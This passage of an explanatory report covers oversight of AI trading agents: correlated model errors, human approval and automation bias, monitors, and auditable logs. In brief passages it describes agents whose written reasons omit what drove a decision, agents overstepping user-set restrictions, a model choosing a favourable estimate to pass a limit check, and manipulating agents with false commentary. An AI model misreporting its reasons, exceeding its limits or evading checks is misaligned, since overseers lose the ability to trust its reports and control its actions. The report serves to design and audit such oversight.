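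(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one agent and ρ the average correlation between agents. Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even a huge number of agents would remove only about half of the variance. The correlation was higher between more capable models. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect.

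Correlated agents can still be good for a market. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with Claude or Gemini models in a simulated market, the price stayed closer to the true value. They then gave every agent unanimous commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower one. In markets with only AI agents, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The test was extreme and resembled an attack more than ordinary bad news.

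Evidence from real trading is also mixed. In the crypto fleet described above, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour on 1 March 2026. They all ran on the same model and had only 12 tokens to choose from. But 93% of the fleet's trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying and others selling. Chen and colleagues found that the returns of AI hedge funds move together less than those of other hedge funds. AI hedge funds can build their own systems and buy their own data, while retail customers mostly share a few commercial models.

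### When every account is within its limits

Suppose 1,000 accounts each hold $300,000 of one company, whose shares trade $100 million a day. Each account is within the $330,000 cap on a single company from the earlier example. One account selling alone, at 10% of the day's volume, could sell its shares in about 12 minutes. Together the accounts hold $300 million, which would take 30 trading days to sell at the same pace. If a false report persuades all the agents to sell on the same morning, each order is only 0.3% of daily volume and every gateway passes it. The price then drops, other accounts reach their loss limits, and their agents sell as well.

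Each gateway can work correctly and still underestimate how long a sale would take when many accounts sell at once, because its calculation assumes that the other accounts do not sell. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*, a Swedish report on retail agents, compares this danger to August 2007, when computer-driven funds whose strategies had seemed independent moved together under pressure.

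### Would a wider mix of models help?

Ross and colleagues' results suggest that buying models from several companies gives less protection than it appears to. Models can differ in how boldly they trade and still make mistakes in the same direction. In Alpha Arena's latest run, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini was willing to sell short and Qwen used high leverage. *Machine Spirits* (2026) also found a wide range of behaviour across models in the same asset-market experiment.

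Mixing different kinds of AI may help more. In an experiment on financial instability described by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), reinforcement-learning agents tended to withdraw early, while language models coped with the same conditions. Varying what the agents read could also help, since the agents in Ross and colleagues' simulation kept prices accurate until they all received the same false commentary. Neither remedy has much evidence yet from markets with real money.

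A firm also has little reason to choose a worse model just to make the market more varied, so supervisors would probably have to take the lead. They could first measure the problem by giving the same scenarios to the agents of the largest firms and brokers and checking how often their mistakes coincide.

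## What should people decide, and can their approval be relied on?

An agent can stay within its numerical limits and still have no good reason for a trade, so many institutions want a person to approve its proposals. Approval protects an institution only if the person notices the bad proposals, and in experiments people miss a lot of them. People do better when they have plenty of time for each decision and know something the agent doesn't. An institution can arrange both for only a small number of decisions, so it has to choose carefully which ones people review.

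### Investment governance without AI

Suppose a university has a $500 million endowment. Its trustees adopt an investment policy statement (IPS) with a target return, a list of permitted assets and the largest loss they will accept. An investment committee approves the broad allocation, such as 60% shares and 40% bonds. Portfolio managers then choose investments within written mandates, and a risk team that doesn't report to them checks what they hold. If a manager with a mandate for large US companies buys shares in a small Canadian mine, the risk team can object that the purchase is outside the mandate without judging whether the mine is a good investment.

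The CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post from a professional body for investment managers, describes this as a system of identifiable decision points. For any material trade, someone can ask who approved it, why, and on what assumptions.

The system is slow because it depends on people's time. According to Ang and colleagues, staff need hours to forecast returns for a single asset class. They often use only one method to build the portfolio, and the committee reviews one recommendation every three or six months.

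### An investment policy for 44 agents

Ang and colleagues keep the IPS and give the analysis to AI agents. Apart from the meta agent that edits the others, their pipeline works in six steps:

1. A macro agent reads economic and market data and decides whether the economy is expanding, late in its cycle, in recession or recovering.
2. Eighteen agents, one for each asset class, forecast returns and volatility and write a memo on their reasons.
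3. A covariance agent estimates how the asset classes move together.
4. Twenty-one agents each build a portfolio by a different method. One of them looks for methods that the others don't use, and another deliberately builds a portfolio unlike the rest.
5. A risk agent reports on every portfolio. The 21 agents each review two rivals and then vote, and the five with the highest scores revise their work.
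6. A chief investment officer (CIO) agent combines the portfolios into one and writes a memo for the board.

People write the investment policy statement (IPS) before the process starts and read the memo after it ends. The example IPS sets some hard limits and some soft targets, and the memo has to explain any target the agents miss. The table compares the example IPS with the portfolio the agents produced in March 2026.

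| Term of the IPS | Type | March 2026 portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Only 18 listed asset classes | Hard | Met |
| Tracking error of at most 6% against a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds | Hard | 2.41% |
| Return of 3 to 4 percentage points above inflation | Soft | 6.87% expected, or 3.9 points above inflation of 3% |
| Volatility of 8% to 12% | Soft | 7.54%, so missed |
| Fall from peak of at most 25% | Soft | 25.6% in a simulation, so missed |

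The macro agent judged the economy to be late-cycle, with a risk of stagnation and inflation, and the CIO agent accepted less volatility than the IPS calls for. With the final weights applied to market returns from 1996 to 2026, the agents' portfolio would have fallen by 25.6%, compared with 34.3% for the 60/40 mix. The difference is mostly because the agents' portfolio had only 44.9% in shares.

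Under this design, both missed targets go to the investment committee, which can't easily fix one without making the other worse. If the committee scaled up the portfolio's risk to reach 8% volatility, and losses grew in proportion, the simulated fall would be 25.6% × 8 / 7.54 ≈ 27%. A different mix of assets might meet both targets. If none does, the trustees have to decide which target matters more to the university, which depends on things like how much of its payroll the endowment covers.

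The committee should also ask how the agents' vote affected the result. The agents ranked the maximum diversification method first, but the CIO agent gave it a weight of only 3.1%. The largest weight, 11.1%, went to a method the agents had ranked 19th of 21. Ang and colleagues say this is intentional. The vote screens the methods and brings out disagreements, while the CIO agent favoured portfolios close to the average of all 21 because return forecasts were unreliable. That is reasonable, but a trustee who hears that 21 agents voted could easily assume that the winner got the most weight.

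All three authors have a commercial interest in such systems. They co-founded the company Altbridge, where Azimbayev is chief executive and Kim is chief technology officer. Ang also co-founded Tau Balance. They present the run as a worked example, not as evidence of outperformance. A second run for the same date could produce different numbers.

### When agents check other agents

In this pipeline, the risk agent enforces the hard limits, and the CIO agent has instructions not to breach them. Ordinary code calculates the tracking error, so anyone can reproduce that number. But if a model decides what to do about it, the check as a whole isn't a deterministic control.

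In March, tracking error was 2.41%, so far below the 6% limit that compliance was hard to misjudge. In a closer case, one reasonable estimate might be 5.9% and another 6.2%. A model could then choose the lower estimate to get its preferred portfolio through, and give a plausible reason. A short program could prevent this by calculating tracking error in one fixed way and blocking any portfolio above 6%. It could also block any portfolio with an asset that isn't on the list.

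No such program can decide whether missing a soft target is justified. The pipeline has other agents challenge that judgment, but Ang and colleagues acknowledge that agents built on the same model may share errors that their reviews don't detect. They suggest using models from several companies, although Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies also make correlated mistakes. *The Self-Driving Portfolio: Promise, Pitfalls, and the Practitioner Gap* (2026), a CFA Institute critique of Ang and colleagues, adds that AI reviewers tend to endorse the work they review. It cites research in which extra reviewers made agents agree sooner but not more accurately. The human committee is therefore the main independent check on the agents' judgment.

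### How well do people review AI recommendations?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Approval software often makes rejecting a trade take more effort than approving it, because approval takes one click and rejection requires filling in a form.

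Professionals can also follow bad advice from AI. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) asked bank and recruitment staff in Italy and Germany to make lending and hiring decisions with an AI's advice. They followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair.

In another experiment, human reviewers made advice more persuasive without measurably improving its accuracy. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with a large German savings bank, in which 27 bankers saw an AI's risk ratings for personal loans and made the final decision on whether to recommend investing in them. Their recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time, and their accuracy was not significantly different from that of the AI alone. Customers were still more likely to follow the advice when they knew a banker had been involved. A follow-up experiment suggested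 that this came mainly from emotional trust, not from a belief that the advice was better. The customers gained because most of the advice was right, but the banker's involvement could have increased their losses if the advice had been bad.

Other studies found that human review did help. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender whose officers interview each small-business borrower for about 30 minutes before accepting or changing an AI's recommendation. On the loans they approved, the officers' changes raised profits on average. The gains were larger when officers learned things the model didn't know, such as whether the borrower's family would help with repayment, and smaller during peak hours, around public holidays and when the officer and borrower came from the same home town.

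*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) also reports a field experiment with loan evaluators. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected a specific error. Seeing the AI's main reasons helped them find these cases, because the reasons sometimes contradicted each other. Evaluators made decisions worse when they disagreed with the AI too often.

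Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also found that radiologists performed better on average when they had contextual information that the AI lacked, but not when they had the AI's predictions. In investing, a trustee may know that the university will need $40 million for a building next year. That is a good reason to reject an allocation, and the agent may have no way of finding it out. A reviewer who sees only the same prices and news as the agent has much less to contribute.

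Automation bias may also be weaker than many experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. This is a fair criticism of the older research, but the European bank staff were professionals too, so expertise alone doesn't solve the problem.

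Better agents may make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people have less reason to pay attention as an AI improves, so a very good AI can lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one. In his experiment with 181 recruiters, those who trusted a high-performing AI too much screened applicants less well. If a trading agent makes one bad proposal in 1,000, a reviewer may see little reason to read the proposals, because approving all of them would be right 99.9% of the time.

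An agent can also persuade its reviewer to make a mistake. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two index funds, one of which was certain to leave them with less money. Advice from a chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when the researchers told the chatbot to promote the better fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when they told the chatbot to promote the worse one. The effect was no smaller when people knew the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. An approver who learns about a trade mainly from the agent's explanation is in a similar position.

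### Twenty-nine seconds for each proposal

If agents make 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour day, a single reviewer working without breaks has about 29 seconds for each (28,800 / 1,000). At the Chinese lender's pace of 30 minutes per case, the same work would take 63 people.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured what people notice at about this speed. Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from an agent that handled e-mail, documents and purchasing. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set, and often only the agent's earlier steps revealed this. For example, a user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

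With an ordinary approval prompt, reviewers took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a full log of the agent's actions, they took 38.6 seconds and approved 32.5%. With a display that stated the combined effect of the agent's steps and linked it to the evidence, they took 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2%, though the difference in unsafe approvals between this display and the log may have been due to chance.

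Reviewing 1,000 proposals at 38.6 seconds each would take almost 11 hours. Suppose 10 of them are bad and the reviewer performs as people did with the full log. The reviewer would stop about seven of the bad proposals and approve the other three. The reviewer would also reject about 124 good trades, because people with the log rejected 12.5% of the harmless requests. A trading desk would probably not tolerate that for long.

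The participants were unpaid volunteers doing office tasks, and professional traders might do better. But half the requests in the experiment were bad, whereas bad proposals are much rarer in real trading, which makes it harder to stay alert.

Many people stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had switched approvals off. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing information because they were short of time, tired or had too much of it. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than trust, so it is weak evidence for giving an agent more authority.

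### Approving trades, exceptions or mandates

A person can approve every trade, only the exceptions, or only the mandate and limits within which the agent trades. The $20,000 account might produce three proposals a week, so its owner can reasonably approve every trade. The owner can spend ten minutes on each and may know something relevant, such as a plan to buy a house. Approving every allocation also suits the Ang pipeline, since the committee gets one proposal a quarter and each can move the whole portfolio.

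At 1,000 proposals a day, approval by exception is more realistic. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version. Ordinary rules first block forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether they could be undone. If 30 proposals a day reach the reviewer, they can spend 16 minutes on each in an eight-hour day.

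The reviewer never sees a bad trade that the rules classify as routine, such as one of the ten small purchases of chip makers in the earlier example. The opposite mistake is to send a person a case that code could have settled. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that traces where an agent's files came from, and it detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test. When the monitor blocked actions by itself, one agent's rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If the monitor had only warned people, and they had then approved a third of the actions it flagged, much of that protection would have been lost. The monitor marks cases with incomplete evidence as "unknown", and those are a better use of a reviewer's time.

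In the third form, people approve the mandate and limits in advance and look at the trades only afterwards. This avoids the time problem, but only if the limits determine which trades are allowed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested all three forms on 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

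People who approved every action blocked 60% of the overreach. Those who saw only what a model had escalated blocked 54%, although the model had escalated all seven actions. People who set standing rules in advance blocked 40%. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the agent asked about. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered. All three groups felt about equally in control. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, so people were not assigned to the groups fully at random.

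A soft target in an investment policy statement works like one of Yan's "ask" rules. The 25% limit on losses in Ang and colleagues' example protects the endowment only if the committee sometimes refuses a portfolio that breaches it. If the trustees know that a 30% fall would force the university to cut staff, they should set a hard limit below 30% instead of relying on themselves to refuse later.

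### What a person needs to oversee an agent

Oversight needs a named person who has the right to stop or change what the agent does, has enough information to judge it, and can respond before the harm is done. A committee that meets every quarter can oversee an allocation, but someone else has to oversee daily trading, with a named deputy to cover that person's holidays.

People react too slowly to be the main safeguard against fast errors. The self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to a Parliament Magazine article that calls for tests of human oversight. Knight Capital relied on people watching a screen, and every ten minutes they spent looking for the cause of the error cost about $100 million.

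The $5 million account from the earlier examples, with orders of up to $300,000 and 60 messages a minute, could go from holding nothing to fully invested in 17 orders, or 17 seconds. No owner can react that quickly, so the cap on gross exposure has to stop the buying. The owner may well have an hour before prices move by 2%, which is enough time to examine the new holdings and decide whether to keep them. If the owner is asleep for eight hours, the overnight limits have to be ones the account can survive without intervention.

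The person also needs information that doesn't come only from the agent. The display that Hossain and colleagues tested takes its facts from a recorder of what the agent did, not from the agent's own description. More detail isn't always better. In the experiment behind the FCA's *Credit where credit is due*, consumers looked for mistakes in AI credit decisions. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions* reports that listing the data used made wrong inputs harder to spot, though it helped people challenge faulty logic. In 2022, a Citigroup trader clicked past 711 warnings shown in one box.

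A right to refuse also has to be usable. A manager who has to explain every rejected trade but no approved ones will learn to approve. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that loan officers added less value when they had fallen behind their peers in the number of loans approved.

### Should committees stop looking at trades?

The CFA Institute post argues that investment committees should shift to "meta-decisions", such as where to accept autonomy, how to control it and what evidence to require before expanding it. When a system trades at 3 a.m., the important human decision was setting its limits. The post recommends that the committee approve those limits as it does the investment policy statement (IPS), and that no single team be able to widen them. At each meeting, the committee would review how often the system comes close to its limits, where people overrode it, and how its behaviour changes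 with the market.

This is a better use of a committee's time than glancing at thousands of orders. It also addresses what the post calls governance drift, where a firm widens limits and never tightens them again, as Citigroup did with one of its price thresholds.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives reasons to worry about the move. It draws on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to take over. A committee that sees only summaries may lose the ability to tell whether they are right. After five years of reading that the agent stayed within its limits, committee members may not know how to price bonds they suddenly have to sell. The paper argues from research in other fields and does not test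 investment committees, but the mechanism is plausible. Ang and colleagues raise a similar concern about committees that rubber-stamp the board memo, and suggest that members record a response to each missed target.

A committee can set the limits and still study a few trades closely. At each meeting it could spend an hour on five trades. Ordinary code would pick some at random and some from the largest losses, so that the agent doesn't choose its own examples. Members would see the facts and write down what they would do before reading the agent's reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. Five trades are far too few to measure the agent's error rate, but reviewing them keeps members familiar with prices, sources and the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

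An institution can also measure how often its own reviewers miss bad proposals. Each month, someone outside the trading team could add 20 deliberately bad proposals to the queue, and the gateway would block them from reaching the market even if they were approved. If a reviewer approves 6 of the 20, the best estimate is that they miss 30% of such proposals, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. A few months of results would narrow that range. If the rate stays high, the institution should send that reviewer fewer proposals, or replace the approval with a hard limit wherever code can detect the problem.

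## What records make an automated investment decision auditable?

An institution that tests its reviewers with deliberately bad proposals needs a record of what each reviewer saw and clicked, and auditors need the same kind of evidence for real trades. Suppose the agent with the $20,000 account sells half its holding in a chip maker just before the price recovers, and the owner wants to know whether anything went wrong. The broker's statement covers only what happened in the market, so an auditor would also need records of who authorised the agent and under which limits, what information it had, what it proposed and what the controls decided.

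### Two orders recorded in full

The table gives a complete record for each of two orders like those in earlier examples. In the first, the agent tries to buy more shares of a retailer when the shares it holds and an unfilled order already total 10% of the account. In the second, it sells 20 of its 40 shares in the chip maker. The owner approves every order that gets past the gateway.

| Record | Refused purchase (proposal 1,047) | Accepted sale (proposal 1,048) |
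|---|---|---|
| Authority | Account owner, mandate version 3 | Account owner, mandate version 3 |
| Model and prompt | Model version as the AI company returned it, prompt version 14, settings sent | Same |
| Inputs | Full text of two news articles | Full text of the company's quarterly report |
| Tool calls | News search and holdings lookup, with requests and results; no lookup of open orders | Filing search, holdings and price lookups, with requests and results |
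| Proposed order | Buy 20 shares at $25 or less, "cheap after the sell-off" | Sell 20 shares at $49.50 or more, "customer orders are falling" |
| Facts the gateway fetched | 60 shares held, 20 in an open order, last trade $25, account worth $20,000 | 40 shares held, no open orders, last trade $49.60 |
| Rule version and verdict | Version 12, refused: 100 × $25 = $2,500, or 12.5% of the account | Version 12, passed: worth $990, price within 5% of the last trade, shares owned |
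| Approver | None, because the gateway had already refused | Owner, at 14:22:10, for this exact order |
| Broker's order number | None | Yes |
| Fills | None | 12 shares at $49.52 at 14:22:15; the other 8 expired at the close, leaving 28 |

The tool calls show that the agent proposed the refused purchase without looking up its open orders. The owner can fix that by adding open orders to the holdings lookup. If the log contained only the proposal and the verdict, the agent might seem to have ignored its limit.

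The log needs to include the actual content of each request and result. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that a digital fingerprint of a value can show that the value changed but can't explain the change. Tool names aren't enough either, because different runs can look identical in a log that records only those names. In an experiment in Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 handled the same data problem three times, calling the same four tools in the same order and always deciding to refer the problem to a person. But in one run it worded a search differently and found no earlier cases, while in the other two it found a record of 50.

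Records also have to be easy to connect. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system that develops trading strategies and links each stage's output to the decisions based on it. A language model acting as auditor found all the evidence it was asked for with these linked records. It found 43.2% when given the same files without links or order, and 27.6% when given only the final files. The system's designers ran the test, and a human auditor might have done better with the disorganised files. Still, putting the proposal number on every entry takes almost no effort.

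### Hash chains and missing entries

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has edited the log. A common safeguard uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

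Suppose someone changes "refused" to "passed" in entry 1,047. The entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If they replace that fingerprint too, the one for entry 1,048 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log can recompute all the later fingerprints in seconds, so the owner should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as the auditor. After that, any change to an earlier entry produces a mismatch with the auditor's copy. Someone could still alter or delete entries written since the last copy without leaving a trace.

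A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. In the experiments for *Replayable Financial Agents*, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for requests to Claude that hadn't set a temperature, and a hash chain would have preserved that error.

A chain also cannot reveal an event that the system never logged. In September 2026, Khatchadourian had two small models check whether financial records matched, then removed either the first tool call or all tool calls from each of 48 run logs. Repeated runs still agreed perfectly, and a check of the log's format accepted every shortened version. A check for required tools caught the omissions in only half the runs, because the other half could be done without tools. Comparing the log with a second record, made as each tool finished, caught every omission.

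A trading firm can do something similar by comparing its gateway's log with the broker's list of orders every day. If the broker has an order that the gateway doesn't, either the log is incomplete or the agent has found another route to the market. This comparison doesn't work for refused orders, because the broker never receives them. The software that runs the agent should therefore keep its own list of the orders the agent proposes, under separate credentials, so the firm can compare it with the gateway's log.

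### Rerunning a decision

An auditor can check the gateway's verdict on proposal 1,047 by rerunning rule version 12 on the facts the gateway stored. The calculation should give 12.5% and a refusal every time, even years later. If it doesn't, the log is wrong or the gateway wasn't running version 12.

The model's part of the decision is much harder to repeat. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, selecting each according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

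Rerunning a language model on the same prompt often doesn't reproduce its output, even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He describes giving one of Alibaba's Qwen models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

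The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 back to 1,230, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and rounds 1,238 to 1,240. AI companies process customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, so an agent's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change the outcome when "sell" and "hold" are almost equally probable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of chips matter too, and that the problem is worse in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of thought.

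Many customers can't set the temperature to zero. *PerfArena* (2026), a comparison of models' programming ability, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accept only the default temperature for their reasoning models. Google accepts a setting of zero for Gemini 3.8 Flash but ignores it, as does DeepSeek for V4.1 Flash in its default mode. Of the models tested, only Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash ran at zero. A log entry of "temperature 0" may therefore record a setting that was never applied.

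Khatchadourian measured how much agents vary at default settings. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 100 invented cases three times. Half the cases were suspicious transactions and half were errors in financial data. The table shows how often a run matched the most common result for its case.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
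| Names and order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, requests and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Some of these differences are harmless, such as a reworded note to a colleague. None of the cases involved trading. But the agents often reached the same decision after looking at different evidence, so a matching decision on a rerun doesn't confirm how the agent reached it the first time.

A few matching reruns are also weak evidence that the agent is consistent. If it has a 90% chance of choosing "sell" and a 10% chance of choosing "hold" on each run, three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and eight runs will all agree 43% of the time.

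### The cost of repeatable models

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the chips always add numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

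The slowdown can also affect other customers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing repeatable output could cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%. The paper suggests this is why repeatable-output modes were mostly limited to debugging and verification.

Newer work has made repeatability possible with much less slowdown. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a standard server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. Their system prevents this by fixing in advance the few settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes. The guarantee holds only while the model, hardware, software version and chosen settings stay the same.

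A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can meet those conditions and keep a copy of the model for as long as it likes. A firm that uses a hosted model depends on the AI company, which may change its servers without notice and will eventually withdraw the model. The firm may still have to produce its trading records after the model is withdrawn.

Users of hosted models should therefore save each output when the model produces it, because they may never be able to generate it again. They can still rerun everything else. Mao and colleagues replayed 44 acceptance decisions by rerunning each strategy's tests and reusing the model's saved recommendation. All 44 replays succeeded with the organised records, and none did with the other two versions. For proposal 1,048, an auditor would feed the saved sell order through rule version 12 and compare the result with the log and the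 broker's fills.

### An agent's stated reasons

Ang and colleagues count "natural-language audit trails" among the advantages of their 44 agents, because every recommendation comes with a written justification people can review later. An auditor can check the facts in these justifications. If an agent wrote that it sold because "customer orders are falling", the quarterly report should show falling orders. If orders rose, the agent misread the report or made the claim up.

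An agent's explanation for a sale may be factually correct and still leave out what caused the sale. Anthropic researchers tested for this kind of omission in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such influences more often. But a trading agent could similarly act on a rumour and then cite the quarterly report.

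An agent can also give different reasons for the same decision. In the Claude Sonnet 5 example above, the agent referred the problem to a person in all three runs but worded its reason differently each time. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes DeepSeek R1 giving the same correct answer to a problem twice, with two different derivations. An explanation generated during an audit therefore can't replace one saved at the time of the trade. The variation doesn't prove that either derivation was unfaithful, because there may be several good ways to reach an answer.

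If the model is still available, an auditor can better test a stated reason by rerunning the decision with and without the evidence, such as 50 times with a quarterly report and 50 times without it. If the agent sells 45 times with the report and 43 times without, the report had little effect, even if the agent cited it as the reason. If the agent sells only 5 times without the report, the report clearly matters to its decisions. The test can't prove what caused the original sale, but it is better evidence than the agent's own account. It also works for information the agent shouldn't have used, such as a confidential note about a takeover.

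### Existing rules on records

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires US brokers to keep many business records. Until 2023, a broker that kept them electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that brokers may now use a time-stamped audit trail instead. The trail must include every change and deletion, when it happened, who made it (where applicable), and anything else needed to recreate the original record. A hash chain alone wouldn't meet this standard, because it can reveal that someone changed an entry but can't restore the old text.

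How long a firm must keep a record depends on the type of record and the type of firm. Brokers must keep business communications for three years and investment advisers for five, according to SIFMA, a US securities industry trade association that wants three years for both.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a central database of orders in US shares and listed options. It covers an order from when a broker receives or creates it, through any routing and changes, to its execution or cancellation. Brokers report by 8 a.m. the next day, and the system links the reports so that regulators can follow one order across several firms and exchanges. For the accepted sale in the table, CAT would cover the last two rows but not the quarterly report, the prompt or the agent's reasons.

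CAT wouldn't include the refused purchase, since the order never reached the broker. It also has less information than before about orders that get further. Mondaq's *The CAT’s New Diet* reports that the SEC has ended the requirement to report rejected messages, which should save about $500,000 a year. That saving is reasonable for a database of market activity, but a firm has to keep its own record of refused orders to count its agent's mistakes.

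In the EU, investment firms must keep data on all their orders and transactions for five years. Firms that use high-frequency trading must also store a time-sequenced record of every order, including cancelled ones. Transaction reports must identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. An algorithm's code number helps trace an agent's trades, but it doesn't show which prompt or documents the agent used for a particular decision.

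The most direct guidance on AI records comes from FINRA (2025), the industry body that oversees US brokers. It suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs, and track which model version they used and when. It also warns that an agent's many steps can make its results hard to trace. FINRA states that its report creates no new legal requirements.

All these rules apply to firms. When a retail customer connects an outside agent to a broker, the broker may have the orders and the AI company the prompts and outputs, while nobody has both. The customer should save a copy of the prompts and outputs before the AI company deletes them.

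### Storage and privacy

Market-wide records are expensive. In 2016, the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The database took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times the annual volume in the original plan. The 2026 budget is about $156 million after a series of cuts. Regulators may now delete most data after three years, and Mondaq estimates the annual savings at $23.5 million to $32 million.

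On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the exchanges and FINRA and to pay for it with money from Congress, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Brokers would report much the same information as they do now. Existing duties continue in the meantime, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

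Storing an agent's text costs a single firm very little. If each of 1,000 daily proposals comes with 200 kilobytes of prompts, documents and outputs, a year of 252 trading days adds about 50 gigabytes, which costs perhaps $15 a year to store at ordinary cloud prices. Detailed price data takes far more space, but the firm can keep one shared copy and record which prices each decision used.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete log may contain customers' names, holdings, debts and private messages. Regulators had the same problem with CAT and gradually stopped collecting social security numbers, dates of birth, names and addresses. The database still gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's trades across brokers, but they have to ask the broker for a name. A firm can do the same with its agent's log by putting a code in each entry and keeping the names in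 a separate file that few people can open.

Deleting personal data is difficult if the log is a hash chain, because removing one customer's text breaks the match with its fingerprint. The firm can avoid this by encrypting each customer's text with a separate key and computing the fingerprints from the encrypted version. To erase a customer's data, it destroys that customer's key. The fingerprints still match, but nobody, including the auditor, can read the text. The firm therefore has to keep each key until the legal retention period ends and any dispute over the trades is settled.

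## Who is responsible under present rules?

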